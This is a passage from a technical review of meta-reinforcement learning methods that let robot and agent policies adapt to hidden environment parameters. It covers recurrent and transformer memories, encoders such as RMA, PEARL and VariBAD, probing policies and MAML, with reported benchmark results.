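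### Looking inside trained networks

More than one learned rule can produce good behaviour. Wang and colleagues trained an agent on a task in which action 1 usually leads to state A and action 2 usually leads to state B. One state gives more reward than the other, and the agent has to find out which. Suppose it takes action 2, lands in A by chance and gets a reward. An agent that only repeats rewarded actions would choose action 2 again, while an agent that uses the transition probabilities would switch to action 1. The trained agent switched, which neuroscientists usually interpret as planning with a model of the environment, but Wang and colleagues caution that other explanations exist.

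Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, examined the mechanism directly and found no planning of the usual kind. They trained a three-layer transformer, a network that stores its past steps and looks them up, on small grids and tree-shaped mazes. The hidden quantities were the location of the reward and the appearance of each place. The network received a record of another agent's exploration and had to choose the best action from a given position. They trained it on correct answers instead of by reinforcement learning, so its mechanism may differ from that of an RL² agent.

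In the grids, the network arranged its memories into a map, computed the direction of the goal and moved that way. It took shortcuts through places missing from the record in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% for a chance policy. In the tree mazes, it learned a different strategy. Only 6 of the 127 positions require a left or right turn towards the reward, and everywhere else the best move is back towards the root. The network marked the stored steps on the path from the root to the reward. At decision time, it searched for a marked memory of its current position and moved back towards the root if it found none.

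A path planner needs the steps between its position and the goal, but the network still chose correctly when Fang and Rajan blocked its access to them. A value-based method needs an estimate of future reward at each position, but in the tree mazes such estimates were readable only within two or three steps of the reward. Both learned rules depend heavily on the training family. For example, heading straight for the goal works in an open grid but would fail in one with walls.

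In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied networks that did learn from reward. They trained several kinds of recurrent network on RL²-style trials in mazes and video games, using two very different optimisers. Once an agent had worked out its task, its hidden state settled into a loop that repeated every episode, even though nothing reset the memory between episodes. The hidden state soon returned to this loop after the researchers disturbed either the memory or the agent's position, whereas small disturbances grew in randomly initialised networks.

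To test whether the loops affect behaviour, Li and colleagues gave agents the hidden state that belongs to the best route, keeping only the components most correlated with behaviour and randomising the rest. The agents then settled on the route after about 50 steps instead of about 250. When the researchers randomised only those components, the benefit disappeared. The hidden state therefore contains a compact code for what the agent has learned, and the agent's actions depend on that code.

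Li and colleagues argue that stable loops make a policy robust to disturbances. The same stability might also slow its response to a real change in the physics, which would help explain why the robot hand never quite recovered from losing a joint partway through an episode. Li and colleagues leave open how rewards move the memory from its starting point to the right loop, which is the most important stage for an agent that has to adapt within its first episode.

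### Keeping the history instead of a summary

A recurrent network has to compress its history at each step. If it discards information at step 3 that it needs at step 300, it cannot get that information back. A transformer avoids this by storing past steps and retrieving them through attention. Each stored step has a key that labels it and a value that holds its content. The current step produces a query, and the network combines the stored values, weighting each by how well its key matches the query.

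Several meta-reinforcement-learning agents use this kind of memory. TrMRL (Melo, 2022) attends to individual steps across the accumulated history. ECET (Shala and colleagues, 2025) attends first within episodes and then across them. AMAGO (Grigsby and colleagues, 2024) trains an agent of this type on long sequences. Each new step requires more computation because there is more history to search.

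Najar, Hasani and colleagues propose a compromise in *METTA*, an October 2026 preprint. They compare its computational demands with those of TrMRL and ECET for a trial of H episodes with L steps each. The table gives the growth in computation over the whole trial and the decision times they measured on their own hardware.

| Method | Computation per trial grows as | Time per step, L = 100 | Time per step, L = 500 |
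|---|---|---|---|
| TrMRL | H²L² | 1.1 ms | 9.2 ms |
| ECET (timed with 5 episodes) | HL³ + H³L | 2.1 ms | 21.7 ms |
| METTA | H²L | 2.2 ms | 2.2 ms |

The formula for ECET assumes that the computer processes all episodes in parallel. If it processes them one after another, the first term becomes H²L³. METTA has more fixed overhead, so TrMRL is about twice as fast at 100 steps, but METTA's time per step doesn't grow with the length of the episode. A robot that makes 50 decisions a second has 20 ms for each. At 500 steps, ECET exceeds that limit, while TrMRL and METTA stay within it.

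### A memory that takes gradient steps

METTA's memory is itself a small neural network, with weights M that change during the episode. The input at each step is the same as in RL²: the state, last action, last reward and end-of-episode flag. Learned transformations turn this input into a key k, a value v and a query q. The memory should return v when it receives k, and its error is

ℓ(M; k, v) = ½ ‖f_M(k) − v‖²

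where f_M is the small network with weights M. At every time step t, METTA takes one gradient step to reduce this error and then reads from the updated memory:

M_t = M_{t−1} − η_t ∇ℓ(M_{t−1}; k_t, v_t)

y_t = f_{M_t}(q_t)

The step size η_t is also learned. For example, if the memory is a single number M with f_M(k) = Mk, starting at M = 0, then repeatedly presenting the key k = 1 and value v = 2 with η = 0.5 moves M to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. Each update adds only a fraction of the remaining error. Simpler memories of this kind add the full value every time, even if it is already stored.

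These gradient steps do not use the reward as a target or change the policy's weights. During meta-training, an outer optimiser adjusts the transformations, the step sizes, the memory's starting weights and the policy, using gradients that pass through the memory updates, and so learns which information is useful to store. During deployment, these components stay fixed and only M changes.

M resets to its starting weights at the beginning of every episode. The agent keeps only the memory's final output from each episode as a summary, and uses attention to combine these summaries with its current reading. Attention across episodes therefore covers perhaps ten summaries instead of thousands of steps.

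Najar and colleagues' main result comes from Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. On two of its benchmarks, ML10 and ML45, the test tasks come from families the agent never trained on. METTA succeeded more than 50% of the time on these tasks, well ahead of the other methods. Najar and colleagues averaged all results over five random seeds.

The experiments also used PointMaze, a 7 × 7 maze in which the agent gets a reward only when it reaches a hidden goal. Each trial has ten episodes of up to 500 steps. The table shows how the agents explored after 1.5 million steps of training, with standard errors.

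| Method | Share of maze visited | Overlap between consecutive episodes | Steps to the goal or the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METTA | 0.447 ± 0.036 | 0.792 ± 0.022 | 195 ± 30 |
| ECET | 0.250 ± 0.087 | 0.935 ± 0.028 | 427 ± 45 |
| TrMRL | 0.330 ± 0.031 | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 373 ± 16 |

An overlap of 1 means that TrMRL visited exactly the same cells in every consecutive episode, so the earlier episodes apparently had no effect on where it went. But overlap is ambiguous, because an agent that has found the goal should repeat its route. The number of steps is easier to interpret, and METTA needed about half as many as TrMRL.

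Najar and colleagues tested how much the gradient steps contribute by switching them off and keeping the episode summaries. Success dropped sharply on unseen PointMaze tasks but hardly changed on ML10. The goal's position is visible in ML10, so the agent only has to recognise the type of task, which is easy. In ML1 Push, where the arm has to push an object to a hidden goal, the agent did much worse in the first episode without the gradient steps and was still behind after 25 episodes.

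On ML10, removing the episode summaries hurt performance much more, reducing test success to around 30%. Much of the performance on held-out families therefore seems to depend on carrying information between episodes rather than on the gradient steps. ML1 Push is the more relevant test for an agent that must adapt within its first episode.

Najar and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, mostly using the default settings from each method's published code, and gave every method the same limited amount of experience. Default settings can put a competitor at a disadvantage, and no independent group has yet confirmed the ranking. In the benchmarks, the agent must infer a goal, a target speed or the type of task, so none of them tests whether METTA identifies an unknown friction or mass faster than a plain recurrent network.

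### When to choose a memory policy, and how its training fails

A memory policy suits an agent that must start adapting at its first step, has a fast simulator for meta-training, and may benefit from deliberately testing its environment. The designer doesn't have to specify which parameters matter, and a recurrent policy takes the same short time to make each decision. Such a policy can also track a hidden quantity that changes during the episode. Wang and colleagues trained an agent on bandits whose payout probabilities drifted slowly in some episodes and quickly in others, and it learned to rely more on recent rewards when changes were fast.

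The best kind of memory depends on how the evidence is spread over time. When every step reveals a little about friction, a running summary is enough, and a recurrent network requires the least compute. Stored history is more useful when one rare event, such as a glimpse of the goal, matters hundreds of steps later.

All these networks learn a rule for the family of tasks they trained on. When Wang and colleagues trained agents on bandits in which one arm's payout predicted the other's, the agents did worse on bandits with unrelated arms. A memory policy is a poor choice if engineers need to inspect the agent's estimate of the environment.

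Training can fail before the agent has learned to explore. In the ten-box example, an untrained network doesn't yet respond to the result of a hard push, so hard pushes earn less reward on average than gentle ones, and the optimiser makes them rarer. If they disappear too soon, the network never learns what their results mean. A common remedy is to reward randomness in the policy early in training and withdraw the bonus gradually, as Wang and colleagues did in most of their bandit experiments.

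Long trials bring a related difficulty, because an action at step 5 may not produce a reward until step 500, and the optimiser has to connect the two. On bandits with 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² scored 439 and a near-optimal hand-designed method scored 464. Duan and colleagues then trained the same network to imitate the better method, and it matched that method's score. The network could therefore represent the better policy, but reinforcement learning hadn't found it. Their discount factor of 0.99 may have contributed, since it reduces a reward 500 steps away to less than 1% of its value. When the designer can compute good actions in simulation, training the network to imitate them can avoid this problem.

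Results also vary widely between training runs. Wang and colleagues trained agents to learn, from a single try, which of two unfamiliar pictures earned a reward. Even with the best settings, only 26% of runs with a single-layer memory reached top performance, and 43% with two layers. At those rates, a 95% chance of at least one success would take ten runs with one layer or six with two. The average of a few runs may therefore be far from the result of any single run.

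Duan and colleagues trained RL² agents to find a target in a maze over two episodes, keeping the maze and the target the same in both. In small mazes, successful routes averaged 52 steps in the first episode and 39 in the second, so the memory usually helped. But some agents that reached the target in the first episode forgot where it was and searched for it again in the second.

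## Estimating the hidden parameters explicitly

A recurrent policy learns from a single reward signal both to identify its environment and to act well in it. Many systems split this work between two networks. An encoder turns the context into z, a short list of numbers that describes the environment. The policy takes z as an extra input, so it chooses actions from π(a | s, z). In deployment, the weights of both networks stay fixed and only z changes. When a robot crosses from a rough floor to a slippery one, the new z makes the same policy act differently in the same state.

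The encoder's training objective determines what z contains. If the simulator's true parameters are available, the encoder can learn to reproduce them. It can also learn a z that helps another network predict the next states and rewards, or one that helps a network estimate each action's value, meaning how much reward the action will bring. Suppose that the boxes in the ten-box example also differ in how much they rattle, and that rattling never affects the score. An encoder trained on true parameters has to estimate the rattle if the designer's list of parameters includes it. An encoder trained on prediction has to represent the rattle if the sensors detect it, while an encoder trained on value can ignore it.

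### Reproducing the simulator's parameters

*Preparing for the Unknown* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2017) presents a simple version called UP-OSI, short for "universal policy" and "online system identification". In engineering, system identification means estimating a system's parameters from its behaviour.

They began by training the policy with reinforcement learning across many simulated environments, giving it the true φ as an input. Nothing is hidden at this stage, so the policy only has to learn the best behaviour for each value. They then ran the policy in random environments, recorded short stretches of states and actions, and trained an identifier network to recover φ from each stretch by minimising

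‖φ̂ − φ‖²

where φ̂ is the network's estimate. Each stretch covers three time steps, the fewest from which the network can learn dynamics that involve acceleration.

This first version performed much worse than the policy with the true parameters. The policy had received the correct φ in every recording, so the identifier had learned only from competent motion. In use, a small error in φ̂ led to a poor action, which led to an unfamiliar motion and a larger error. Yu and colleagues therefore ran the policy on the identifier's estimates, labelled the new recordings with the true parameters, and retrained the identifier on the old and new recordings. After three to five rounds, UP-OSI did almost as well as the policy with the true φ.

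The identifier can also follow a change within an episode. On a simulated track with a 10-metre stretch of different friction, a one-legged hopping robot detected the change and performed about as well as when it was given the true friction as input. It performed worse when the input was fixed at the old value.

Yu and colleagues tested UP-OSI on a cart that has to swing up a pole, using longer and heavier poles than any in training. With the identifier's inaccurate estimates, the policy clearly outperformed the same policy given the true values. They suggest that the identifier may have varied its estimate over time, switching between behaviours the policy already had. The policy had never trained with a length above 0.8 metres as its input, so it had not learned how to use an accurate estimate of 1.2 metres. All of these tests took place in simulation.

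### Half a second of walking

*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) applies a similar design to the A1, a real four-legged robot that weighs about 12 kg. The method, Rapid Motor Adaptation, uses no camera. The robot receives only its joint angles and speeds, its body tilt and whether each foot is touching the ground.

Training has two phases, both in simulation. In the first, the simulator supplies 17 numbers: the payload's mass and position, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction and the local terrain height. An encoder compresses these into a vector z of eight numbers, which the walking policy receives along with the current state and last action. The encoder and policy train together by reinforcement learning, so z keeps the information that helps the robot walk. This phase took 1.2 billion simulated steps, or about 24 hours on a desktop computer with one graphics processor.

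The 17 numbers are not available on the real robot, so the second phase trains an adaptation module to estimate z from the last 50 states and actions by minimising ‖ẑ − z‖². As in UP-OSI, the robot walks using the module's estimates during this training. Because the module starts with random weights, the data include plenty of bad walking that it can learn to recover from. This phase took three hours.

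On the robot, the 50 steps span half a second. The module updates ẑ about ten times a second, while the policy chooses joint positions 100 times a second using the latest ẑ. Kumar and colleagues also tried a single network that took the history directly as input. It produced an unnatural gait and performed poorly in simulation, and the robot's computer could run it at only 10 decisions a second.

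The robot walked on sand, mud, dirt and tall vegetation without failing. It walked down steps on a hiking trail in 70% of attempts and crossed piles of cement and pebbles in 80%, although it had not trained on stairs or on soft or sinking ground. With plastic over its feet, it crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs. In one of these runs, components of ẑ shifted when the feet began to slip and stayed at their new values while the surface remained slippery. The robot could carry up to 12 kg, twice the heaviest payload in training.

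Kumar and colleagues measured in simulation how much each part contributed. The test ranges were slightly wider than the training ranges, and the environment's parameters changed about once a second on average.

| Policy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Receives the true z | 76.2% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 73.5% |
| One robust policy, trained without z | 62.4% |
| Estimates the 17 parameters directly | 56.5% |
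| Rapid Motor Adaptation, module switched off | 52.1% |

The module recovers about 11 of the 14 points that separate the robust policy from the informed one. To limit damage to the hardware, the team compared the full system on the real robot with only two alternatives, the manufacturer's controller and their own policy with the module switched off. Without the module, the policy often stayed upright but failed to move forward under heavy loads. In simulation, switching off the module worked less well than training a robust policy from the start, so the real-world comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of adaptation over a good robust policy.

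### When different parameters produce the same data

In that table, a policy that estimates the 17 parameters directly does worse than one that estimates nothing. This is partly an identifiability problem, because the data cannot separate parameters whose effects cancel, as when the cart's mass and motor force both double.

Because of this ambiguity, training on squared error can produce a wrong estimate, since the estimate with the lowest expected error is the average of all the values that fit the data. Suppose a robot drags a box at constant speed. The force it needs is proportional to the friction coefficient times the mass, so a 4 kg box with a coefficient of 0.2 needs the same force as a 1 kg box with a coefficient of 0.8. If the two are equally likely, the best estimate by squared error is a 2.5 kg box with a coefficient of 0.5, which would need 56% more force than either.

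Rapid Motor Adaptation reduces this problem because z can represent the required force without separating mass from friction. Kumar and colleagues add that z need not be physically correct, as long as it leads to the right action. But the encoder receives the true parameters, so it can still give different values of z to two environments that the robot's sensors can't distinguish. The adaptation module can then only average the two values.

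Hidden parameters are also harder to estimate when there are more of them. Zhou, Pinto and Gupta (2019), in *Environment Probing Interaction Policies*, trained UP-OSI on a simulated hopping robot. Its mean squared error rose about a thousandfold, from about 0.00001 with two hidden parameters to about 0.01 with eight.

### Damage that was not on the list

A list of parameters also limits what the designer can prepare for. A broken leg may not correspond to any mass, friction or motor strength in the simulator. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) dropped the explicit estimate and trained one long-memory transformer on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with legs, wheels or both. The transformer's memory can reach back about 18 seconds in the paper's example configuration, and carries over when the robot falls and starts again. Liu and colleagues argue that a few hundred milliseconds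 of history contain too little information when bodies vary this much.

They tested the same network on real robots that were not part of its training. When they locked one knee of a four-legged robot in mid-walk, it tipped forward, then shifted its weight and began walking on the other three legs within two to three seconds. After they cut off a robot's lower legs, it stepped in place for seven or eight seconds before moving forward with large thigh swings. A two-legged configuration without ankle motors fell in its first episode but walked stably in its third. A rolling robot switched to walking when they locked its wheels and went back to rolling when they unlocked them. These demonstrations show that such recoveries are possible, but without success rates we can't tell how often they happen.

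The simulated results are easier to compare. Liu and colleagues tested ten robot models that were not used in training, each in 1,000 environments, and measured progress towards a goal on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Policy | Average progress |
|---|---|
| Specialist trained on the test robot | 0.99 |
| LocoFormer, after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 |
| LocoFormer, no practice | 0.96 |
| Receives the robot's body geometry, remembers 64 steps | 0.78 |
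| Recurrent network, same training as LocoFormer | 0.37 |

Accurate information about the body's geometry did not make up for a short memory, although the policy still had to infer masses and other dynamics that geometry leaves out. LocoFormer needed about 500 times as much training computation as a specialist. Its internal activations for four humanoid robots started out similar but separated into distinct clusters within five seconds, so the network apparently forms something like z without a designer specifying it.

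### PEARL tries one hypothesis at a time

The other training signals don't require the true parameters. *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) introduced PEARL, which trains its encoder on the value of actions. Hoppmann and Scholz call PEARL a landmark among methods that infer the task, and later work often uses it as a benchmark.

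PEARL represents its belief as a Gaussian distribution over z. The encoder processes each past transition (s, a, r, s') separately and outputs a mean μₙ and a variance σₙ². PEARL multiplies these individual Gaussians together, which for each component of z gives

1/σ² = Σ 1/σₙ²

μ = σ² Σ μₙ/σₙ²

Transitions with a small variance therefore get more weight, and 100 equally informative transitions give a standard deviation one tenth as large as a single transition would. The order of the transitions has no effect.

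Each training update then has five steps:

1. Draw a context c from data the agent collected recently in one training environment.
2. Encode c and sample one z from the resulting distribution q(z | c).
3. Draw a separate batch of steps from everything the agent has ever collected there.
4. Update a critic, the network Q(s, a, z) that estimates the return after each action, and update the encoder along with it.
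5. Update the policy so that it favours actions to which the critic gives a high value, while keeping some randomness.

Leaving out the discount factor, the losses for the critic and the encoder are

L_critic = [ Q(s, a, z) − (r + V(s', z)) ]²

L_encoder = L_critic + β KL( q(z | c) ‖ N(0, I) )

V is a slowly updated estimate of the next state's value. The KL divergence measures how far q(z | c) lies from the prior, a standard Gaussian, and β sets the weight of this penalty. Putting information into z therefore lowers the loss only if it improves the critic's estimates enough to outweigh the penalty. Rakelly and colleagues found that training the encoder this way worked better than training it to reconstruct states and rewards, or to maximise the policy's returns directly.

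Using separate batches lets the policy and critic reuse old data, so meta-training needs much less experience. The encoder still needs fairly recent data, because its context in a new environment will come from the current policy. When Rakelly and colleagues drew the context from the agent's entire history, performance fell significantly.

In a new environment, PEARL samples a z from the prior and acts on it for a whole episode. It then adds that episode to the context, computes a narrower distribution and samples again. This is Thompson sampling, which averaged only 5 points in the ten-box example. Over further episodes, the average rises to 12.5 in the second, 16.25 in the third and eventually almost 20, because a single episode of hard pushes identifies the friction for all later episodes. PEARL therefore suits a robot that can practise for a few episodes. Rakelly and colleagues scored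 it after two episodes of data collection, which corresponds to K = 2.

Holding one hypothesis for a whole episode produces purposeful exploration. In a navigation task with a hidden goal and a reward only near that goal, PEARL travelled to one possible location after another. A version with a single fixed estimate instead of a distribution failed because it could explore only through randomness in individual actions. In five of the paper's six main benchmarks, the hidden parameter is a goal, direction or speed. Only one, a walker with randomised body parameters, has hidden dynamics.

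A single Gaussian can also describe the possibilities poorly. Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Reutilization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, object that it blurs the boundaries between distinct kinds of task by compressing them into one smooth space. They use a mixture model that can add components as new kinds of task appear. Their tasks differ mainly in what the robot should do rather than in its physics, but the objection would apply equally to a robot whose motor is either intact or broken.

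### VariBAD acts on its uncertainty

An estimate of medium friction could mean that the agent has measured medium friction, or that it has no evidence and is reporting the average. The best action may differ between the two cases, so a policy that receives only the estimate cannot always choose well. VariBAD gives its policy the whole belief, as a mean and a standard deviation for each component of z.

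A recurrent encoder updates this belief, written q_t(z), after every step. During training, a second network called the decoder takes a sample of z and each state-action pair and predicts the next state and reward. *VariBAD* trains the two networks to maximise, for each time step t,

ELBO_t = E[ log p(states and rewards of the whole trial | actions, z) ] − KL( q_t ‖ q_{t−1} )

where the expectation is over z drawn from q_t. ELBO stands for "evidence lower bound", because the expression is never greater than the log-probability that the model gives to what happened. The first term is high when the decoder predicts well. It covers steps after t as well as before, so after three steps the encoder already has to produce a belief that helps predict parts of the environment the agent hasn't reached. The KL term penalises changes to the belief from one step to the next, so the belief should move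 only when the improvement in prediction justifies it. The belief starts as a standard Gaussian.

The full objective adds the policy's expected return J:

J + λ Σ ELBO_t

The sum runs over every step, so the encoder learns to produce a usable belief after any amount of experience. In practice, VariBAD trains the policy and the prediction networks with separate optimisers, and it doesn't train the encoder on the policy's reinforcement learning loss. At deployment, it discards the decoder and takes no gradient steps.

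The policy can learn in this way to explore only when the belief is wide. In the ten-box example, it could push hard at once and average 18 points in the first episode. In the paper's small test, a 5 × 5 grid with a hidden goal, the agent searched the cells it had not yet visited and came close to the Bayes-optimal policy. The standard deviations fell almost to zero when it found the goal. The decoder also let the researchers read the probability that the agent's belief assigned to a reward in each cell, which they could not have done directly with an ordinary recurrent policy.

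On four simulated robot benchmarks, only VariBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode. PEARL started to perform well in the third, as expected, since it wasn't designed to maximise reward in a single episode. Without its decoder and prediction objective, VariBAD is essentially RL², which learned more slowly and less stably. Since both adapted within the first episode, this suggests that the explicit belief mainly makes training easier. As in PEARL's benchmarks, the dynamics are hidden only in the walker task.

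A drawback of training on prediction is that z has to encode everything that helps the decoder, including details such as rattling that don't affect the best action. According to the paper, outside the training family the encoder may also update its belief incorrectly, and the policy may not have learned how to act on the unfamiliar belief that results.

### A good estimator can still receive no evidence

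Even a perfect encoder, whatever its training signal, will only return the prior if the robot in the ten-box example always pushes gently. Similarly, the dragged box's mass and friction can't be told apart while it moves at constant speed. A quick tug would separate them, because a heavier box accelerates less for the same force in excess of friction.

UP-OSI and Rapid Motor Adaptation are especially prone to this problem because their policies receive information about the true φ in training, so training does not reward them for looking for it. Suppose that z is 1 for high friction and 0 for low. Before the first push, the adaptation module's best estimate is 0.5, a value the policy never received in training. The policy has therefore not been trained to choose between a hard push and a gentle one. If it pushes hard, the robot averages 18 points. If it pushes gently, the estimate stays at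 0.5 and the robot finishes with 10.

Suppose the robot could also tap a box harmlessly, which would earn no points but reveal the friction. A policy that already knows the friction would never tap, because tapping would only waste a turn. A network trained to imitate this policy would never learn to tap either, however accurately it copied the actions.

Walking usually gives a robot evidence about its load and the ground at every step, because both affect how its actual joint movements differ from the ones it commanded. Rapid Motor Adaptation suits tasks like this, but it is less suitable when the robot has to take extra actions to get that evidence.

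Training the encoder and policy together, as VariBAD does, can teach the policy to probe its environment, but learning may be slow to start. Meng and colleagues point out that the encoder needs informative data, while the policy needs a useful estimate from the encoder to collect that data. They train the encoder on a simplified robot that keeps position and velocity but leaves out the complicated body, then reuse the encoder to direct the controllers of more complex robots.

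### Training a policy to probe first

Another solution is to give the job of gathering evidence to a separate policy with its own reward. Zhou and colleagues trained a probing policy that acts for ten steps. An encoder turns those steps into z, and a task policy then uses z to do the actual work. To score a probe, they compared two networks that predict the next state during the task, only one of which receives z:

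probe reward = error without z − error with z

A probe earns a high reward only if it makes the environment easier to predict. Part of the prediction data came from putting several environments in the same state and applying the same action in each, to make the differences between them easier to see.

They tested the method in simulation on the hopping robot with eight hidden parameters and on an arm that strikes an object towards a target, where the object's mass and damping are hidden.

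| Policy | Hopping reward (higher is better) | Final distance from target (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Receives the true parameters | 1,474 | 0.133 m |
| Probes first | 1,303 | 0.162 m |
| Last ten states and actions as input | 1,143 | 0.259 m |
| Ten random actions first | 1,101 | 0.410 m |
| UP-OSI | 1,033 | 1.113 m |
| No memory, randomised training | 1,025 | 0.297 m |
| Recurrent policy | 917 | 0.418 m |

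Random actions helped little in hopping and made striking worse, so the choice of probe mattered. Zhou and colleagues also tried rewarding the probe with the final task score, which is closer to what the designer wants. That reward did worse than their prediction reward on both tasks. They attribute this to the difficulty of assigning credit, since a high task score doesn't show that the probe was good.

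In these tests, the environment returned to its starting state after each probe, so the probe could not leave the robot in a worse position for the task. The learned probe looks much less useful without this reset. When the task had to continue from wherever the probe left the robot, the hopping reward fell to 1,193, with a standard deviation of 304 between training runs, barely above the 1,143 of the policy with ten steps of history. On the striking task, the advantage over a memoryless policy disappeared.

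*Single Episode Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zha and colleagues, 2019) presents a method designed for the harder case in which the agent has only one episode. Its motivating example is sepsis treatment, where doctors cannot predict a patient's response but can measure it in the blood soon after treatment begins. The hospital stay is the only episode, so the agent cannot start again after testing a drug.

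Yang and colleagues use a probing policy to control a small fraction of the episode, perhaps 5%. An encoder estimates z from this short record, and the control policy uses that estimate for all the remaining steps. The control policy trains on the encoder's estimates, so it gets practice handling their errors. The agent also needs no rewards in deployment, which matters when the reward depends on something that only a simulator can measure. Yang and colleagues report significantly higher total rewards than the model-based method of Killian and colleagues, with computation times orders of magnitude shorter.

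They process the probe's steps in order because they argue that some differences between environments only show up over several steps. Rakelly and colleagues have good reason to ignore the order in PEARL, because if the state contains everything relevant and φ is constant, Bayes' rule multiplies the same probabilities in any order. Order matters when the sensors leave something out, such as a velocity or a delay, or when φ changes during the episode.

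The probe's reward is the autoencoder's ELBO for the probe's own short record, so a probe scores well if the networks can encode and reconstruct what happened. This can favour the wrong action. In the ten-box example, a gentle push has the same result on every floor, so it is trivial to reconstruct and would score higher than a hard push. Yang and colleagues argue that any randomness in the environment prevents such uninformative probes from scoring well, because records from different environments will still differ. The ten-box floors have no such randomness, so this argument does not apply to them. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the ELBO reward worked better than rewards for disturbing the state strongly or acting unpredictably.

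Zhou and colleagues' reward avoids this problem because a gentle push cannot improve the predictions. But their reward doesn't account for whether the information is worth the task reward lost to get it. If the robot had only one box to push, their reward would still favour a hard push, even though a gentle one yields more task reward on average.

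## Adapting by gradient steps or by updating a model

A recurrent network or an encoder adapts using a rule it learned in meta-training, which may be wrong in an unfamiliar environment. An agent can instead use gradient descent to reduce an error measured in the new environment. The main choice is whether to update the policy's weights, the weights of a dynamics model, or only a short vector that describes the environment.

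### MAML learns where to start

In MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, the adaptation rule is ordinary gradient ascent. Meta-training learns only the weights from which it starts. Write J_φ(θ) for the expected return, in the environment with hidden parameter φ, of a policy with weights θ. The inner step is

θ' = θ + α ∇J_φ(θ)

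where α is the step size. The outer objective is to choose θ to maximise

E[ J_φ(θ') ]

with the expectation over environments. The score counts only after the step, so the starting policy can itself be poor. One round of meta-training goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of environments.
2. Run the policy θ for several episodes in each and estimate the gradient there.
3. Take the inner step, which gives each environment its own θ'.
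4. Run new episodes with each θ'.
5. Change θ to raise the returns of those new episodes, differentiating through the inner step.

In deployment, the agent only collects episodes and takes inner steps.

The ten-box example shows why the starting point matters. Suppose the policy has a single weight w, which sets the probability of a hard push to p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). A push then earns 1 + 2p on average if friction is high and 1 − 4p if it is low. Ordinary training on both floors maximises the average, 1 − p, so it drives p towards 0. Gradient steps from there barely change the policy, because the gradient with respect to w contains the factor p(1 − p). From p = 0.5, one exact gradient step with α = 4 moves p to 0.88 on the high-friction floor and to 0.02 on the low-friction one. MAML looks for starting points like p = 0.5. On their simulated running tasks, Finn and colleagues found that a policy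 pretrained on all the tasks was sometimes a worse starting point than random weights.

Differentiating through the inner step requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation. On an image-classification benchmark, leaving them out made the network computation about a third faster and hardly changed the accuracy.

### Why each step needs fresh episodes

The agent doesn't know the dynamics, so it has to estimate the gradient of its return from its actions and rewards. The basic estimator makes each action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed, which can mislead on small samples. For example, at p = 0.5, a single gentle push earns 1 point and makes gentle pushes more likely on both floors, although it reveals nothing about the friction. The estimated gradient has the right direction only when the agent averages over many pushes.

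The estimate also applies only to the policy that produced the data. After one gradient step the policy chooses different actions, so a second step needs new episodes. Finn and colleagues used 20 episodes of 200 steps for each gradient step in most of their running tasks and 40 episodes in one, so K in the meta-training objective is at least 20. A robot that makes 50 decisions a second would need 80 seconds to collect the 4,000 steps for one update, whereas Rapid Motor Adaptation adapts using the last half second of data. Plain MAML is therefore far too slow to adapt within an episode. Finn and colleagues also tested it in reinforcement learning only on tasks with a hidden goal position, direction or speed, not on tasks with hidden dynamics.

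Noise makes adapting by gradient steps harder on real robots. In *Rapidly Adaptable Legged Robots via Evolutionary Meta-Learning*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2020) replaced the gradient step with a form of hill climbing that tolerates noise better. Their four-legged robot adapted its walk to changed dynamics with less than three minutes of real data, though that is still too slow for a robot that is about to fall. The method significantly outperformed earlier gradient-based ones.

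### Every transition is a training example

Learning a dynamics model removes this obstacle. The model predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the agent observes the actual next state one step later, so it doesn't have to wait for a return. Old data also stay useful after the agent changes its behaviour, because the environment responds to a given action in the same way whichever policy chose it. But the agent needs a way to turn predictions into actions, and it must know or learn the reward function.

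Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent that repeats four operations at every time step:

1. Start from the meta-trained model weights and take a gradient step that reduces the prediction error on the last M transitions.
2. Use the adapted model to simulate many action sequences, and choose actions according to their predicted reward.
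3. Carry out only the first action and record the result.
4. Reset the model to its meta-trained weights.

Meta-training applies the same operation to short segments of recorded data, adjusting the starting weights so that a model fitted to M steps predicts the next K steps well. M and K are fixed in advance, and this K is unrelated to free episodes. The method assumes only that the environment stays the same over a short segment, so nobody has to tell the agent when a leg breaks.

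In simulation, Nagabandi and colleagues disabled joints on a running robot, sent it up and down slopes steeper than any in training, and ran it across floating blocks. They also disabled a leg of a four-legged robot while it was running. When every method had 1.5 to 3 hours of experience, theirs performed best in all these tests. An ordinary model, updated with the same kind of gradient step but without meta-training, adapted too slowly. On the floating blocks and when the leg suddenly failed, the adaptive model also beat a fixed model trained on unlimited data from the test environment. With far more data, however, MAML's policy did better on the robot with the disabled leg.

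The team then used a small six-legged robot, with 30 minutes of random driving on each of carpet, styrofoam and turf as training data. Adaptation made no clear difference on those three surfaces. Across 12 combinations of surface and path, the robot followed the path more closely with the adaptive model in five and with the fixed model in six, and the two tied in one. In conditions missing from training (a leg removed, a slope, a load to pull or a wrong estimate of its own position), the robot followed its path substantially better with the adaptive model than with either alternative. These runs took place in a motion-capture room, and an external computer did the planning and sent ten commands a second.

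The planner treats the adapted model as correct, so it never chooses an action just to gain information. This is certainty equivalence again, and it can be adequate for a walking robot because ordinary steps already provide information about the dynamics.

### Fitting a few hidden numbers

A full network has many thousands of weights, most of which describe physics that all the environments share. Latent-variable models keep those weights fixed, or nearly so, and adapt a short vector z, which is an extra input to the model. The agent searches for the z that best fits the new data, whereas PEARL and VariBAD use an encoder that outputs z in one pass.

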